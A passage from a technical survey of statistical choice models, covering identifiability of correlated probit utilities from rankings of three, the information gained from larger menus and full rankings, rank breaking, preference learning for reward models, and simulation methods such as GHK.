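On this evidence, the attraction effect is real when options are set out as rows of numbers, but doubtful as a general law of choice. It would be a poor reason to abandon random utility models for bus passengers, though a better reason for caution when people compare specifications on a screen. A modeller can let an option's utility depend on the other options available, and *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) looks for such dependence in records of choices. This dependence is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn a reward function, because a camera whose value changes with the other cameras on offer has no single value for a learning system to maximise.

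## Sushi and films: what choices among three reveal that pairs cannot

In the bus example, the car's share rose to 0.428 because the two buses had an assumed correlation of 0.8. A modeller who has only records of choices must estimate the correlation. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues ask what kind of choices make this possible. They take the probit model with correlated utilities for n options and try to recover the means and the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each option's utility and the covariance of each pair. They prove that rankings of three options are enough, but that comparisons between two options are not, however many an observer collects.

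### What there is to recover

Choices never determine the unit of utility, or any random quantity added to every option's utility, so both have to be set by convention. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues subtract the average of all n utilities from each one, so that the utilities always sum to zero, and then choose the unit so that the variances sum to n.

Transport researchers have known for decades how many unknowns remain. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, counts n − 1 differences between means and n(n − 1)/2 variances and covariances, minus one because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Three options therefore have four unknowns, two for the means and two for the variances and covariances. Two options have only the difference in means, although Bunch found a published study of travel choices that treated a covariance parameter as free in that case too. Even when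 a model has the right number of parameters, different values of them can lead to the same choices. This happened for three options with one form of the covariance matrix, which was printed in a 1979 book on the model and reused by later researchers.

### Why pairs fall short

Thurstone's law gives the probability that option i beats option j as Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/sᵢⱼ), where sᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities. Comparing the two options many times gives a precise estimate of the ratio (μᵢ − μⱼ)/sᵢⱼ, but not of its numerator and denominator separately. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 ratios, one for each pair, which is n − 2 fewer than the number of unknowns. Three options give three ratios for four unknowns, and ten options give 45 ratios for 53 unknowns.

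The theorem shows that with three or more options, whatever the true means and covariances are, infinitely many other combinations give exactly the same pairwise probabilities. If two options have equal means, they split evenly whatever their covariance is, so that covariance can change without affecting any pair. If all the means differ, shifting some of them slightly and adjusting the standard deviations of the differences in proportion keeps every ratio of mean difference to standard deviation the same. The covariance matrix remains valid if the shift is small enough. The worst case is when all the means are equal, as with the buses, because pairs then contain no information about the covariances.

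The three options again have means of 1, 0 and 0 and variances of 1, but now the second and third are correlated. Whatever the correlation, the first beats either of them in a pair with probability 0.760, and each of those two beats the other with probability 0.5. But the probability that the first is the best of all three rises with the correlation, from 0.588 at −0.8 to 0.634 at 0 and 0.705 at 0.8.

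When the means are equal, the observer can infer the correlation between the car's leads over the two buses from the car's share, using the arcsine formula from the bus example, which *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020) also gives. A share of 0.428 implies a correlation of 0.90. If the car is independent of the buses and all the variances are equal, the correlation between the buses is 0.8.

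### One menu of three is not enough either

That calculation assumed equal means, which picks from the three-option menu alone could not have justified. The probabilities of the three picks add up to one, so only two of them are independent, too few to determine four unknowns. The softmax fit to the buses showed that a share of 0.428 for the car is also consistent with two unrelated buses and a slightly better car. Only the even split when the options are offered in pairs rules that out.

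The proof accordingly starts from full rankings of three options, which combine both kinds of data through an identity:

P(i over j over k) = P(j over k) − P(j is best of the three).

If j beats k, then either i beats j, which gives the ranking i, j, k, or j is the best of the three. For the buses, the red bus beats the blue one with probability 0.5 and is the best of the three with probability 0.286, so the ranking car, red bus, blue bus has probability 0.5 − 0.286 = 0.214. Three pairwise probabilities and two best-of-three probabilities determine the probabilities of all six rankings.

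"Best-of-three" data suffice only if the observer also has the pairwise probabilities, a condition that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues often leave out. The simplest way to collect both is to also ask people for their second choice. With four or more options, overlapping menus of three supply at least as many numbers as there are unknowns, so first choices alone might be enough, but the proof does not establish this.

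*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) later reached a similar result for a quite different model of choice, in which two cognitive systems, one of them deliberate, are active at once. Choices between two options are not enough to separate the deliberate ranking from the other system's influence. In this model, adding an option always raises the odds of choosing the best option over any of its rivals, so choices from menus of two and three options together are enough to calculate the parameters.

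### Six slices of a plane

Subtracting the average from a person's three utilities makes them sum to zero. Any two then determine the third, so each person corresponds to a point in a plane. For each pair of options, the points where the two tie form a straight line through the origin. The three lines cut the plane into six slices of 60 degrees, one for each ranking. The population forms an oval Gaussian cloud over this plane, and the probability of a ranking is the share of the cloud in its slice. The task is to find the cloud's centre and shape.

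1. Stretch the plane until the cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The lines remain straight and still pass through the origin, but the slices no longer all measure 60 degrees. The unknown shape of the cloud has become a set of unknown angles.
2. Use the pairwise probabilities to find how far the cloud's centre is from each line. The share of a round cloud on one side of a line is Φ(d), where d is the distance of the centre from the line, counted as positive if the centre is on that side.
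3. Take two of the lines and the wedge that lies beyond both of them as seen from the centre. With the distances fixed, the share of the cloud in this wedge grows steadily as its angle widens, so only one angle fits the observed share.
4. Turn the angles into standard deviations. Option 1's lead over option 3 equals its lead over option 2 plus option 2's lead over option 3. This makes the standard deviations of the three leads the sides of a triangle, and the angles from the previous step are the angles of that triangle.

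The bus example shows how this works. The means are equal, so the round cloud is centred on the origin and each slice's share is its angle divided by 360 degrees. At a correlation of 0.8, the two rankings with the car in the middle each have probability 0.072, or 26 degrees, and the other four each have probability 0.214, or 77 degrees. A triangle with angles of 26, 77 and 77 degrees has two equal sides and a third that is 0.447 times as long. The square of 0.447 is one fifth, which is the ratio of the variances found earlier for these differences, 0.4 and 2.

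Only the triangle's shape is determined, because the unit is arbitrary. With more than three options, the triangles must be scaled consistently. Two triples with two options in common share a side, so one triangle can be scaled until the shared sides match. Starting from options 1, 2 and 3, this fixes the size of every triangle that contains options 1 and 2, then of every triangle that contains option 1, and then of all the rest. This gives the standard deviation of the difference between every two options, in a single unit. Multiplying each standard deviation by the ratio from Thurstone's law gives the difference between the two options' means. The convention that utilities sum to zero then determines one set of means and one covariance matrix.

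Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call these the first identifiability guarantees for the model. Bunch had already worked out the maximum number of parameters that could be estimated and which forms of the covariance matrix were equivalent. Their paper adds a proof that choices from small menus determine all the remaining parameters.

### How many rankings it takes

The proof assumes exact probabilities, and real data give only frequencies. To estimate every mean and covariance to within ε, it is enough to have a number of rankings of the order

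n² · ε⁻² · γ⁻²⁴,

apart from a constant and some logarithmic factors. Here γ is a floor on the probabilities, in the sense that every ranking of every three options must occur with probability at least γ.

The method uses at most n² triples, although the number of possible triples grows with n³. It selects them so that a short chain of triangles with shared sides links any two pairs of options. Scaling errors build up along such a chain, but its length grows only with the logarithm of n, which limits this build-up.

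No method could scale much better with the number of options or the required precision. The covariance of two options affects only observations in which both are on the menu. The proof of the lower bound uses two models that differ in the covariance of one pair, and shows that reliably telling them apart requires on the order of 1/ε² observations containing that pair. A ranking of three options covers only three pairs, so the total number of rankings must be at least on the order of n²/ε². Doubling the number of options or halving the permitted error therefore requires about four times as many rankings.

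The bound also contains a factor of γ⁻²⁴. Six rankings share a total probability of 1, so γ is at most 1/6 and this factor is at least about 5 × 10¹⁸. Halving γ multiplies the bound by 17 million. These figures are useless for planning a survey. The exponent is large because the proof multiplies the worst-case errors of successive steps, which contributes 20 for a single triple and 4 for joining the triples together. The lower bound contains no γ, so the method is near-optimal only with respect to n and ε.

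In practice, an experimenter learns more about covariances from triples whose members are about equally popular. If 999 people in 1,000 prefer fatty tuna to cucumber rolls, the three rankings that put cucumber above fatty tuna have a total probability of 0.001, and the rarest of them has at most a third of that. Almost no observations fall into the slices for those rankings, so their angles remain uncertain.

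### Predicting the rest of a ranking

In the experiments, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues draw six options that a person has ranked, reveal the order of four, and predict which of the other two the person prefers. The softmax rule's noise terms are independent, so the revealed order doesn't affect its prediction, which is always the option that is more popular overall. The probit model can use the order. The program draws many sets of utilities from the fitted distribution, keeps those that agree with the revealed order, and counts how often the fifth option beats the sixth among them.

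The first test uses simulated choices, for which the true means and covariances are known. The table gives the median accuracy.

| True means | True covariances | Softmax | Probit from pairs | Probit from threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal | Random | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Equal | All 1 or −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Random | None | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Random | Random | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
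| Random | All 1 or −1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With equal means, the model fitted to pairs does no better than a coin toss, as the theorem implies. With unequal means, pairwise choices leave only n − 2 numbers undetermined, and the same model recovers much of the structure. In the last row it does as well as the model fitted to choices among three. When two utilities have a correlation of 1, the same option wins every time, and pairwise data show this. Fitting covariances to pairs can also do harm. In the fourth row the true covariances are zero, but the fitted ones are not, and the model scores four percentage points below the softmax rule.

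### Sushi, jokes and films

The real data come from a Japanese survey of sushi preferences, a collection of rated jokes, and the film ratings of Netflix and of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Only the sushi data are rankings, and sushi A is the only part of them in which every person ranked every option. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues turned the ratings into rankings and tested on the 10 per cent of users they had kept out of training. They also tried matrix completion, a standard recommendation technique that estimates how each user would rate each item. The film rows in this table differ in the minimum number of ratings a film needed to be included.

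| Data | Softmax | Matrix completion | Probit from pairs | Probit from threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi A | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Sushi B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Jokes | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MovieLens, 1,000 ratings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| MovieLens, 50,000 ratings | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Netflix, 10,000 ratings | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Netflix, 150,000 ratings | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

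The study covers sixteen such combinations of data and settings. The probit model fitted to choices among three beats the one fitted to pairs in all sixteen, by one to five percentage points. It beats the softmax rule in one, sushi A, loses to it in one, and ties with it to two decimal places in the other fourteen. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement over the softmax rule "modest", which overstates it. The softmax rule also beats the probit model fitted to pairs in all sixteen. Someone with only pairwise data would therefore have predicted these choices better by ignoring correlations than by trying to estimate them.

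Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain to strong differences between the means. Some films and some kinds of sushi are much more popular than others, so information about a person's tastes seldom reverses the prediction. Accuracy can also stay the same when a model improves. Suppose that 66 per cent of people prefer tuna to egg, and that a better model can split them into two equal groups, in which 80 per cent and 52 per cent prefer tuna. It will still predict tuna for everybody and be right 66 per cent of the time, although its probabilities are much more informative. A score based on the predicted probabilities, such as the likelihood of the held-out choices, might have shown a clearer difference between the models.

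A further problem with the film data is that people give many films the same rating, and the conversion to rankings allows tied films to appear in either order. If such ties also occur in the test pairs, no model can predict them. Sushi A, where the correlations did help, has complete rankings and no ties. Even there, the gain may be close to its limit, since a method that predicts directly from the training users' rankings, without any model of utility, also reached 0.68.

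### Reading the covariances

One use of the covariances that does not depend on accuracy is to show which options appeal to the same people. In the Netflix data, the estimated correlation is 0.56 between the first two *Spider-Man* films, 0.57 between the two parts of *Kill Bill*, and 0.66 between the first two parts of *The Lord of the Rings*. It is −0.45 between *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation*, and −0.41 between *Pearl Harbor* and *Memento*. The model had no information about plots or directors in this case, so it is encouraging that films from the same series correlate positively.

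The MovieLens results are harder to believe. The highest correlations include *Father of the Bride Part II* with *GoldenEye* (0.61), *City Slickers II* with *Little Women* (0.59) and *Braveheart* with *Little Women* (0.53). All these films date from the mid-1990s, and the correlations may partly reflect who was rating films at the time, or just estimation error.

Each correlation also depends on the convention that makes the utilities sum to zero. In the three-option bus example, this convention changes the correlation between the buses from 0.8 to 0.36, and the correlation between the car and each bus from 0 to −0.82, without changing any choices. A negative correlation between two films may therefore mean only that people who love one like the other less than they like most other films, not that they dislike it.

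Two research teams had fitted probit models to data on how commuters in Washington, D.C. chose between driving, sharing a ride and taking the bus. One team assumed independent random errors and the other allowed correlated ones. Bunch converted both sets of estimates to the same form and found no striking differences between them. But converting correlated errors to independent ones does not always work. In another of his examples, it produces a variance of −0.4, which is impossible. This happens whenever the triangle of standard deviations has an obtuse angle, and the choices then rule out independent utilities. Bunch recommends estimating the covariances of the utility differences first, because choices determine those, and then deciding how to interpret them.

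### Choosing what to put on the menu

A restaurant that can offer only two kinds of sushi should choose the pair for which the expected utility of each customer's better option is highest, and this depends on the covariances. Suppose that fatty tuna, tuna and sea urchin have mean utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the utilities were independent, the expected utility of the better option would be 1.47 for the two tunas and 1.35 for fatty tuna with sea urchin, so the restaurant should serve the two tunas. But if the two tunas have a correlation of 0.9, and fatty tuna and sea urchin have one of −0.5, the expected utilities are 1.10 and 1.47, so it should serve fatty tuna with sea urchin. People who dislike fatty tuna mostly dislike the other tuna too, so adding it does little for them.

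Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found the same pattern in sushi A. All the models chose fatty tuna for a menu of one. For a menu of two, the softmax rule chose fatty and ordinary tuna, the probit model fitted to pairs chose fatty tuna and eel, and the probit model fitted to choices among three chose sea urchin and one of the tunas. (Which tuna is unclear, because the paper lists it as "maguro (fatty tuna)" but uses "maguro" for ordinary tuna elsewhere.) In the last model, the utility of sea urchin has a high variance and is negatively correlated with the utilities of both tunas.

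They then checked how many of the held-out people would find their favourite on each menu. Menus of two or three items chosen using the probit model fitted to choices among three did better than those chosen using the softmax rule. This measure does not account for how much people mind getting their second choice, and the test covers only one dataset. The result is still the study's best evidence that the covariances are worth estimating, because the softmax rule led to different, worse menus. The study's stated motivation is reward models for language-model answers, where the correlations would let a system adapt to a user after a few choices, but none of its experiments use such answers.

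## How much more a larger menu teaches

Choices among three options can reveal correlations between utilities that choices between two leave undetermined. If the utilities are independent and the modeller knows the shape of their noise, choices between two options are enough to estimate the mean utilities, and a larger menu only makes the estimates more precise. How much more precise depends heavily on the shape of the noise.

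### The information in one pick

Fisher information measures how much the probability of the observed choices changes when a parameter changes slightly. The variance of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the information collected.

Suppose a menu has k options with equal mean utilities and independent noise from the same distribution, and a person picks one. If the mean of the chosen option had been higher by a small amount δ, the pick would have been more probable by some fraction sδ. Raising all k means together changes no choice, so the effects of raising each mean separately must add up to zero. By symmetry, raising the mean of one rejected option therefore makes the pick less probable by a fraction sδ/(k − 1). The total information is the sum of the squared sensitivities:

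s² + (k − 1) · (s/(k − 1))² = s² · k/(k − 1).

For the softmax rule with standard Gumbel noise, the sensitivity s is one minus the probability of the pick, or 1 − 1/k, and the total is also 1 − 1/k. For Gaussian utilities with variance 1, s equals m, the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, and the total is k·m²/(k − 1). This total rises from 0.637 with two options (m = 0.564) to 2.63 with ten (m = 1.539).

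These totals are in different units of utility, so each is best compared with the total for a pair under the same noise. The table shows how many choices between two options are as informative as one choice from k.

| Noise | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (softmax) | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Laplace | 1.69 | 2.04 | 2.21 |
| Gaussian | 1.69 | 2.22 | 4.13 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 2.08 | 3.13 | 8.27 |
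| Uniform | 1.69 | 2.67 | 13.89 |

Under the softmax rule, one pick from a menu of any length gives less information than two choices between pairs. A pick from ten options shows that the chosen option beat the other nine, but all nine wins depend on the same draw of its noise, so a single lucky draw can produce them all.

### Why the upper tail matters

The sensitivity s is the relative steepness of the noise density at the winning draw, averaged over all the draws that could have won. The longer the menu, the further the winning draw lies in the upper tail, so the shape of that tail determines how much more we learn from a long menu.

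If an option's mean is either 0 or 0.1 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, a utility of 1 is 1.10 times as likely under the higher mean, and a utility of 3 is 1.34 times as likely. A win against strong competition is therefore better evidence of a high mean than a win against weak competition. With Gumbel noise, the ratio is close to 1.105 whether the utility is 5 or 50, because the upper tail falls by the same proportion with every step. Beating more rivals then adds little evidence. With uniform noise it adds a lot, because the noise has a maximum. An option with a higher mean can reach utilities that its rivals cannot, and the winner on a long menu is usually close to the maximum.

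For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails on both sides, the value of a pick rises to 2.26 pairs for a menu of seven and then declines towards 2 as the menu grows. A menu of seven is therefore slightly more informative than a menu of a thousand.

Vojnovic and Yun (2016), in *Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models*, used this quantity to derive general bounds on the error. When menus of a fixed size are drawn at random from n options, the number of picks needed for a given mean squared error is proportional to n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and inversely proportional to the information in one pick. If the noise density has an upper limit, the error can fall no faster than 1/k² as the menu size k grows. It does fall that fast when the density stays above some positive constant over its whole range, as a uniform density does. Such noise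 must end abruptly at a maximum, which seems unrealistic for a person's taste in lunches.

They conclude that for all the models used in practice the error depends little on the size of the menu. This is right for the softmax rule but too pessimistic for the Gaussian model, because their result for Gaussian noise is only a loose bound. The exact information under Gaussian noise grows roughly with the logarithm of k. A choice among ten options gives about as much information as four choices between pairs, and a choice among a hundred gives about as much as ten.

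Picking the best of ten options is as informative as 1.8 pairwise choices under Gumbel noise and 8.3 under reversed Gumbel noise, although both kinds of noise give the same pairwise choice probabilities. It can also matter whether a person is asked for the best or the worst option. Picking the worst of ten under Gumbel noise is the mirror image of picking the best under reversed Gumbel noise, so if utilities had Gumbel noise, asking for the worst would be more than four times as informative as asking for the best.

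### Unequal options and unbalanced schedules

These figures all assume equal mean utilities. In general, the total information in a pick under the softmax rule is one minus the sum of the squared choice probabilities. If one option on a menu of ten is chosen 90 per cent of the time and the other nine share the rest equally, the information is 0.19, compared with 0.5 for a pair of equally good options. A menu designer will therefore learn more from two closely matched options than from a long menu with an obvious winner.

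Vojnovic and Yun's simulations do not test this, because all the true utilities in them are zero. For each menu size from two to ten, they drew 100 random menus from ten options and repeated this 100 times, comparing Gumbel with uniform noise, both with variance 1. As the menu grows from two options to ten, the formula predicts that the mean squared error falls from about 0.10 to 0.055 with Gumbel noise, and from about 0.12 to 0.009 with uniform noise. The simulated errors followed these patterns, levelling off with Gumbel noise and heading towards zero with uniform noise.

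Precision also depends on which options appear together. If one group of football teams never plays another group, no number of matches can place all the teams on one scale. The error bounds account for this through algebraic connectivity, a number that is zero when the options fall into separate groups and higher when the comparisons link them more evenly. In the 2014–15 season, each English Premier League team played every other team twice, and the connectivity was about 0.5, the value for a balanced schedule. In the NBA, the American basketball league, teams meet some opponents more often than others, and the connectivity was about 0.375. The upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square of the connectivity, so the uneven schedule nearly doubles the bound. Under the softmax rule, replacing pairs with larger menus could gain at most about that much, however large the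 menus.

People on the labour platforms TopCoder and Taskcn compete to have their work selected, and they choose which contests to enter. Vojnović and Yun found that, in the 2012 contests, connectivity tended to fall as they included more of the less active participants. They used the records only to measure connectivity, so it remains untested on these data whether contests with more entrants give better estimates of skill.

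### Breaking a pick into pairs

Because software for pairwise comparisons is simple and widely available, analysts may convert a pick from a larger menu into pairs, which is called rank breaking. If a person picks soup from a menu of soup, curry and a sandwich, the analyst records that soup beat curry and that it beat the sandwich, then treats the two records as independent comparisons. A more cautious version keeps only one of the records, chosen at random.

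Vojnović and Yun prove that both versions are consistent under the softmax rule, meaning the estimates approach the true utilities as data accumulate. This is because independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) makes the odds between soup and curry the same in picks from the menu of three as in a true pair. Each record is therefore correct on its own, and the only false assumption is that the records are independent of one another.

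Their error bounds for the two versions differ only by a constant factor, although one version uses k − 1 records from each pick and the other uses one. A calculation at equal utilities shows why. If the analyst keeps one random loser, each pick provides exactly one pair's worth of information. Keeping all the losers preserves all the information in the pick, but this is still less than two pairs' worth. If all the losers are kept, though, the analyst's software will treat a pick from ten options as nine independent comparisons. It will therefore overstate the information by a factor of five and report standard errors less than half as large as they should be.

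Gaussian utilities do not satisfy IIA, so the same shortcut gives biased estimates. In the earlier example with means of 1, 0 and 0, the first option beats the second in 77.6 per cent of the records from picks among three, compared with 76.0 per cent when only those two are offered. Thurstone's law converts 77.6 per cent into a gap of 1.07, but the true gap is 1. With nine weaker options instead of two, the estimated gap is 1.31. More data will not remove the bias, because the estimates converge on the wrong number. An analyst who assumes Gaussian noise therefore has to use the probability of the whole pick.

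### Full rankings

Ranking all k options gives much more information than picking the best one. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices, first from all k options, then from the remaining k − 1, and so on. When the options have equal utilities, the information from these choices adds up, so a ranking of three, four or ten options is worth 2.3, 3.8 or 14.1 pairwise comparisons, compared with 1.3, 1.5 or 1.8 for a pick. The shape of the noise matters much less for rankings than for picks. With Gaussian utilities, the rankings are worth 2.3, 3.6 and 12.4 pairwise comparisons.

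Rank breaking is also safer with full rankings. In any random utility model, soup is ranked above curry exactly when its utility is higher, whatever else is on the menu. Splitting each ranking of k options into all k(k − 1)/2 pairs therefore gives the right proportion for every pair, even with Gaussian noise.

Keeping only some of the pairs can reintroduce bias. Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019), in *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, asked people to rank objects by their similarity to a reference object, and kept only the comparisons between neighbours in each ranking. Under a Plackett-Luce model, these comparisons would over-represent the rankings in which a strong option and a weak one came out close together, making the weak option look better than it is. In the softmax version of the three-option example, they would give a gap of 0.85 instead of the true 1.154.

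Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the true Plackett-Luce likelihood with the split version, which treats all the pairs in a ranking as independent. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and people rank according to the Plackett-Luce model. Both methods recover the weights, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rankings. The true likelihood has the smaller variance once there are enough data. Their error bound for a limited number of rankings is smaller for the split version, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

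In their simulations, with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the true likelihood became more accurate than the split version as the data grew, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four. When rewards are equal, splitting loses about 6 per cent of the information in a ranking of four, 12.5 per cent in a ranking of nine, and never more than a quarter.

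Zhu and colleagues also show that good estimates of the weights do not guarantee good decisions. In one example with four options, a learner that chooses the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has seen. A cautious learner's loss shrinks towards zero because it marks down options the data cover poorly. Since pairs are a special case of rankings, the example also rules out a general guarantee for longer menus. If an important option is rare in the data, the remedy is to mark it down or collect more comparisons that include it.

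### Choosing the menus during learning

Zhu and colleagues work with rankings that have already been collected, whereas Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, study a learner that chooses which answers to have ranked. In each round a question arrives at random, the learner selects up to K possible answers, and a person ranks them. The learner again assumes the Plackett-Luce model and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. After T rounds it must answer any new question, and its loss is the average difference in reward between the best answer and its own.

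The algorithm starts each menu with the two answers whose comparison would reduce its uncertainty most. It then adds answers one at a time as long as the average uncertainty on the menu does not fall. If every menu has K answers, the leading term of the bound on the algorithm's loss after T rounds is proportional to d/√(KT). Increasing the menu from two answers to eight halves this term, as would running four times as many rounds. Earlier bounds for learning from rankings stayed the same or got worse as rankings got longer, even though longer rankings contain more information.

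Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than the order of d/(K√T). At one point they describe this lower bound as matching the upper bound, but the two differ by a factor of √K. The Fisher information in a full ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, which suggests that errors fall as 1/√K, as in the upper bound.

The bound has a second term, which shrinks faster with T but starts out very large because it grows exponentially with the permitted size of the weights. If all the hidden constants are 1, then with five features, menus of five options and weights of length at most 1, the second term stays larger than the leading term for about 20 million rounds under the split likelihood, and for far longer under the true likelihood.

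The experiments are therefore better evidence for practice than the theorem. In a simulation with 100 questions, 100 possible answers and 200 rounds, the loss fell as the menu size K rose from 2 to 10. With menus of five, it ended at 0.04 for the true likelihood and 0.02 for the split one, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for menus chosen at random. The split version did better even though it uses the data less efficiently in theory. Lee and colleagues explain that selecting a menu with the true likelihood requires averaging over possible rankings, which they could only approximate.

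Experiments on two collections of real questions and answers, with 20,000 rounds and up to seven answers per menu, showed the same benefit from larger menus. But a separate language model, trained to score answers, supplied the rankings. It does not get tired or careless, as a person might, when a menu grows from two answers to seven.

The choice of menus can matter more than their length. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, presents a method that chooses which lists people will rank before any answers are collected. The paper gives the example of a large set of lists that are all alike except one. Only that list contains information about one of the features, but a learner that picks lists at random will rarely ask about it. The paper's method asks about it more often.

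### Minutes and mistakes

So far every question has counted equally, but people take longer to answer questions with longer menus. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed crowd workers as they judged whether words were positive or negative. Labelling one word took 4.37 seconds on average. Selecting the most positive or most negative word from a list of k and labelling it took about 4.01 + 0.63k seconds, or 6.5 seconds for four words. Ranking the whole list and marking where the positive words end took about 4.41k − 0.32 seconds, or 17.3 seconds for four words.

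They then used artificial annotators, based on human ratings of words, to simulate how many answers a program would need to classify words with 75 per cent accuracy. Multiplying each number of answers by the average time per answer gives the total working time.

| Question | Answers needed | Seconds each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Select from four and label | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
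| Rank four and label | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, but selecting takes slightly less time. A label carries at most one bit of information, or 0.23 bits per second. A labelled selection from four words carries at most three bits, or 0.46 per second. A labelled ranking of four words has 120 possible outcomes, so it carries at most 6.9 bits, or 0.40 per second. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues print 4.3 bits for the ranking, which disagrees with their formula. When their program chose questions to maximise the expected information per second, it cut learning time by more than 57 per cent compared with labels alone.

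Their formula for selection times also allows a rough comparison between pairs and larger menus. The table shows the Fisher information in a pick divided by the time the pick takes, scaled so that the value for a pair is 1. The calculation assumes that the options are equally good and that the formula holds for lists of up to ten.

| Menu size | Seconds | Softmax, per minute | Gaussian, per minute |
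|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 1.07 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 0.92 | 2.11 |

If the softmax rule is right, lists of four words give the most information per minute, but only a fifth more than pairs. If the noise is Gaussian, lists of seven to ten words give about twice as much as pairs.

Longer menus might also make people less accurate. If the standard deviation of the noise grows by some factor, the information falls by the square of that factor. Under the softmax rule, a 22 per cent increase in the noise would cancel the advantage of picking from four options over picking from two. The noise would have to nearly double to cancel the advantage of ranking four options. Zhu and colleagues consider only short rankings for this reason, and cite a 2003 recommendation that people compare no more than seven options.

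The direct evidence suggests the opposite, at least for lists of moderate length. Canal and colleagues collected rankings from people and report that answers were more consistent for longer lists than for comparisons of two objects with a reference, and did not take excessively longer. They suggest that the additional objects provide context. Someone asked which of two objects is more like a third may not know whether to judge by colour or by shape, and another object can make the intended criterion clear. This would improve consistency but conflict with a random utility model, which assumes that the value of an option does not depend on the rest of the menu.

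The times in the table are for single words, which people read at a glance. If the options are long texts, reading may take up most of the time, and a menu of four then takes about twice as long as a pair. Under the softmax rule, a pick from four is worth only 1.5 pairs, so pairs would be a better use of the time. A full ranking of the four is worth 3.8 pairs, and the person has already read the options, so there is a good argument for collecting rankings of language-model answers.

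## Computing the probability for many options: the LITE estimators

To fit a model to choices, a learner has to calculate the probability of every observed choice each time it adjusts the parameters. Under the softmax rule, a simple formula gives this probability. With Gaussian utilities, an option is best when its utility exceeds each of the k − 1 others, so the probability that it is best is an integral over k − 1 dimensions. Thurstone's law gives a closed form for two options, and the arcsine formula gives one for three options with equal means, but there is no closed form in general.

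The same problem arises elsewhere in statistics. *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (2016) covers its general form, computing the probability that a set of Gaussian variables satisfies several linear inequalities, and lists uses including spatial statistics and confidence bands. Fasano and Denti (2025), in *Multivariate Gaussian cumulative distribution functions as the marginal likelihood*, say that computing such probabilities is often a bottleneck and that most of the efficient algorithms rely on random draws.

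### Counting winners

The simplest method is to simulate the choice. A program draws a set of utilities n times, records which option is highest each time, and divides each option's count by n. The method can handle correlated utilities, because a matrix calculation turns independent random numbers into correlated ones. The estimate is right on average, and Menet and colleagues use it as the ground truth for judging faster methods.

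Sampling is slow, however, because the error after n draws shrinks only as 1/√n. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound, 18,445 draws are enough to keep the error in one probability below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. On a menu of k options a typical probability is about 1/k, so the permitted error has to shrink as the menu grows. Menet and colleagues conclude that the number of draws must grow with k², which makes the total computation proportional to k⁴. This is pessimistic, because for an option with probability 1/k, a sample of 100 × k draws already gives a relative standard error of 10 per cent. The total computation then grows with k³, which is still steep. With 625 options, Menet and colleagues' reference calculation took 915 seconds on a graphics processor for a single set of probabilities.

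Counting has a worse defect when the estimates are used in a likelihood. An option with a probability of 0.01 has a 37 per cent chance of winning none of 100 draws. If that happens and a person did pick the option, the estimated probability of the pick is zero, and the log-likelihood of the whole dataset is minus infinity, however well the model explains the other choices. Adding a small constant to every count avoids the infinity but biases the result. The counts also change in jumps. With a fixed set of draws, a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves every winner the same, so the estimated likelihood has no slope for a gradient-based algorithm to follow.

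### The GHK simulator

Economists usually solve both problems with the GHK simulator, named after John Geweke, Vassilis Hajivassiliou and Michael Keane. It handles the rivals one at a time and calculates part of the probability exactly at each step. In the earlier example with means of 1, 0 and 0, suppose the person picked the first option.

1. Calculate the probability that the first option leads the second. Thurstone's law gives 0.760.
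2. Draw a lead over the second option at random, from the positive values only.
3. Given this lead, calculate the probability that the first option also leads the third, which is higher when the lead is larger. A lead of 1.71 over the second option gives 0.866, and a lead of 0.29 gives 0.701.
4. Multiply the two probabilities. The products here are 0.658 and 0.533.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the products, which gives 0.634.

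With more options, the program also samples a positive lead over the third option, then over the fourth, and so on. Each competing option adds one factor to the product.

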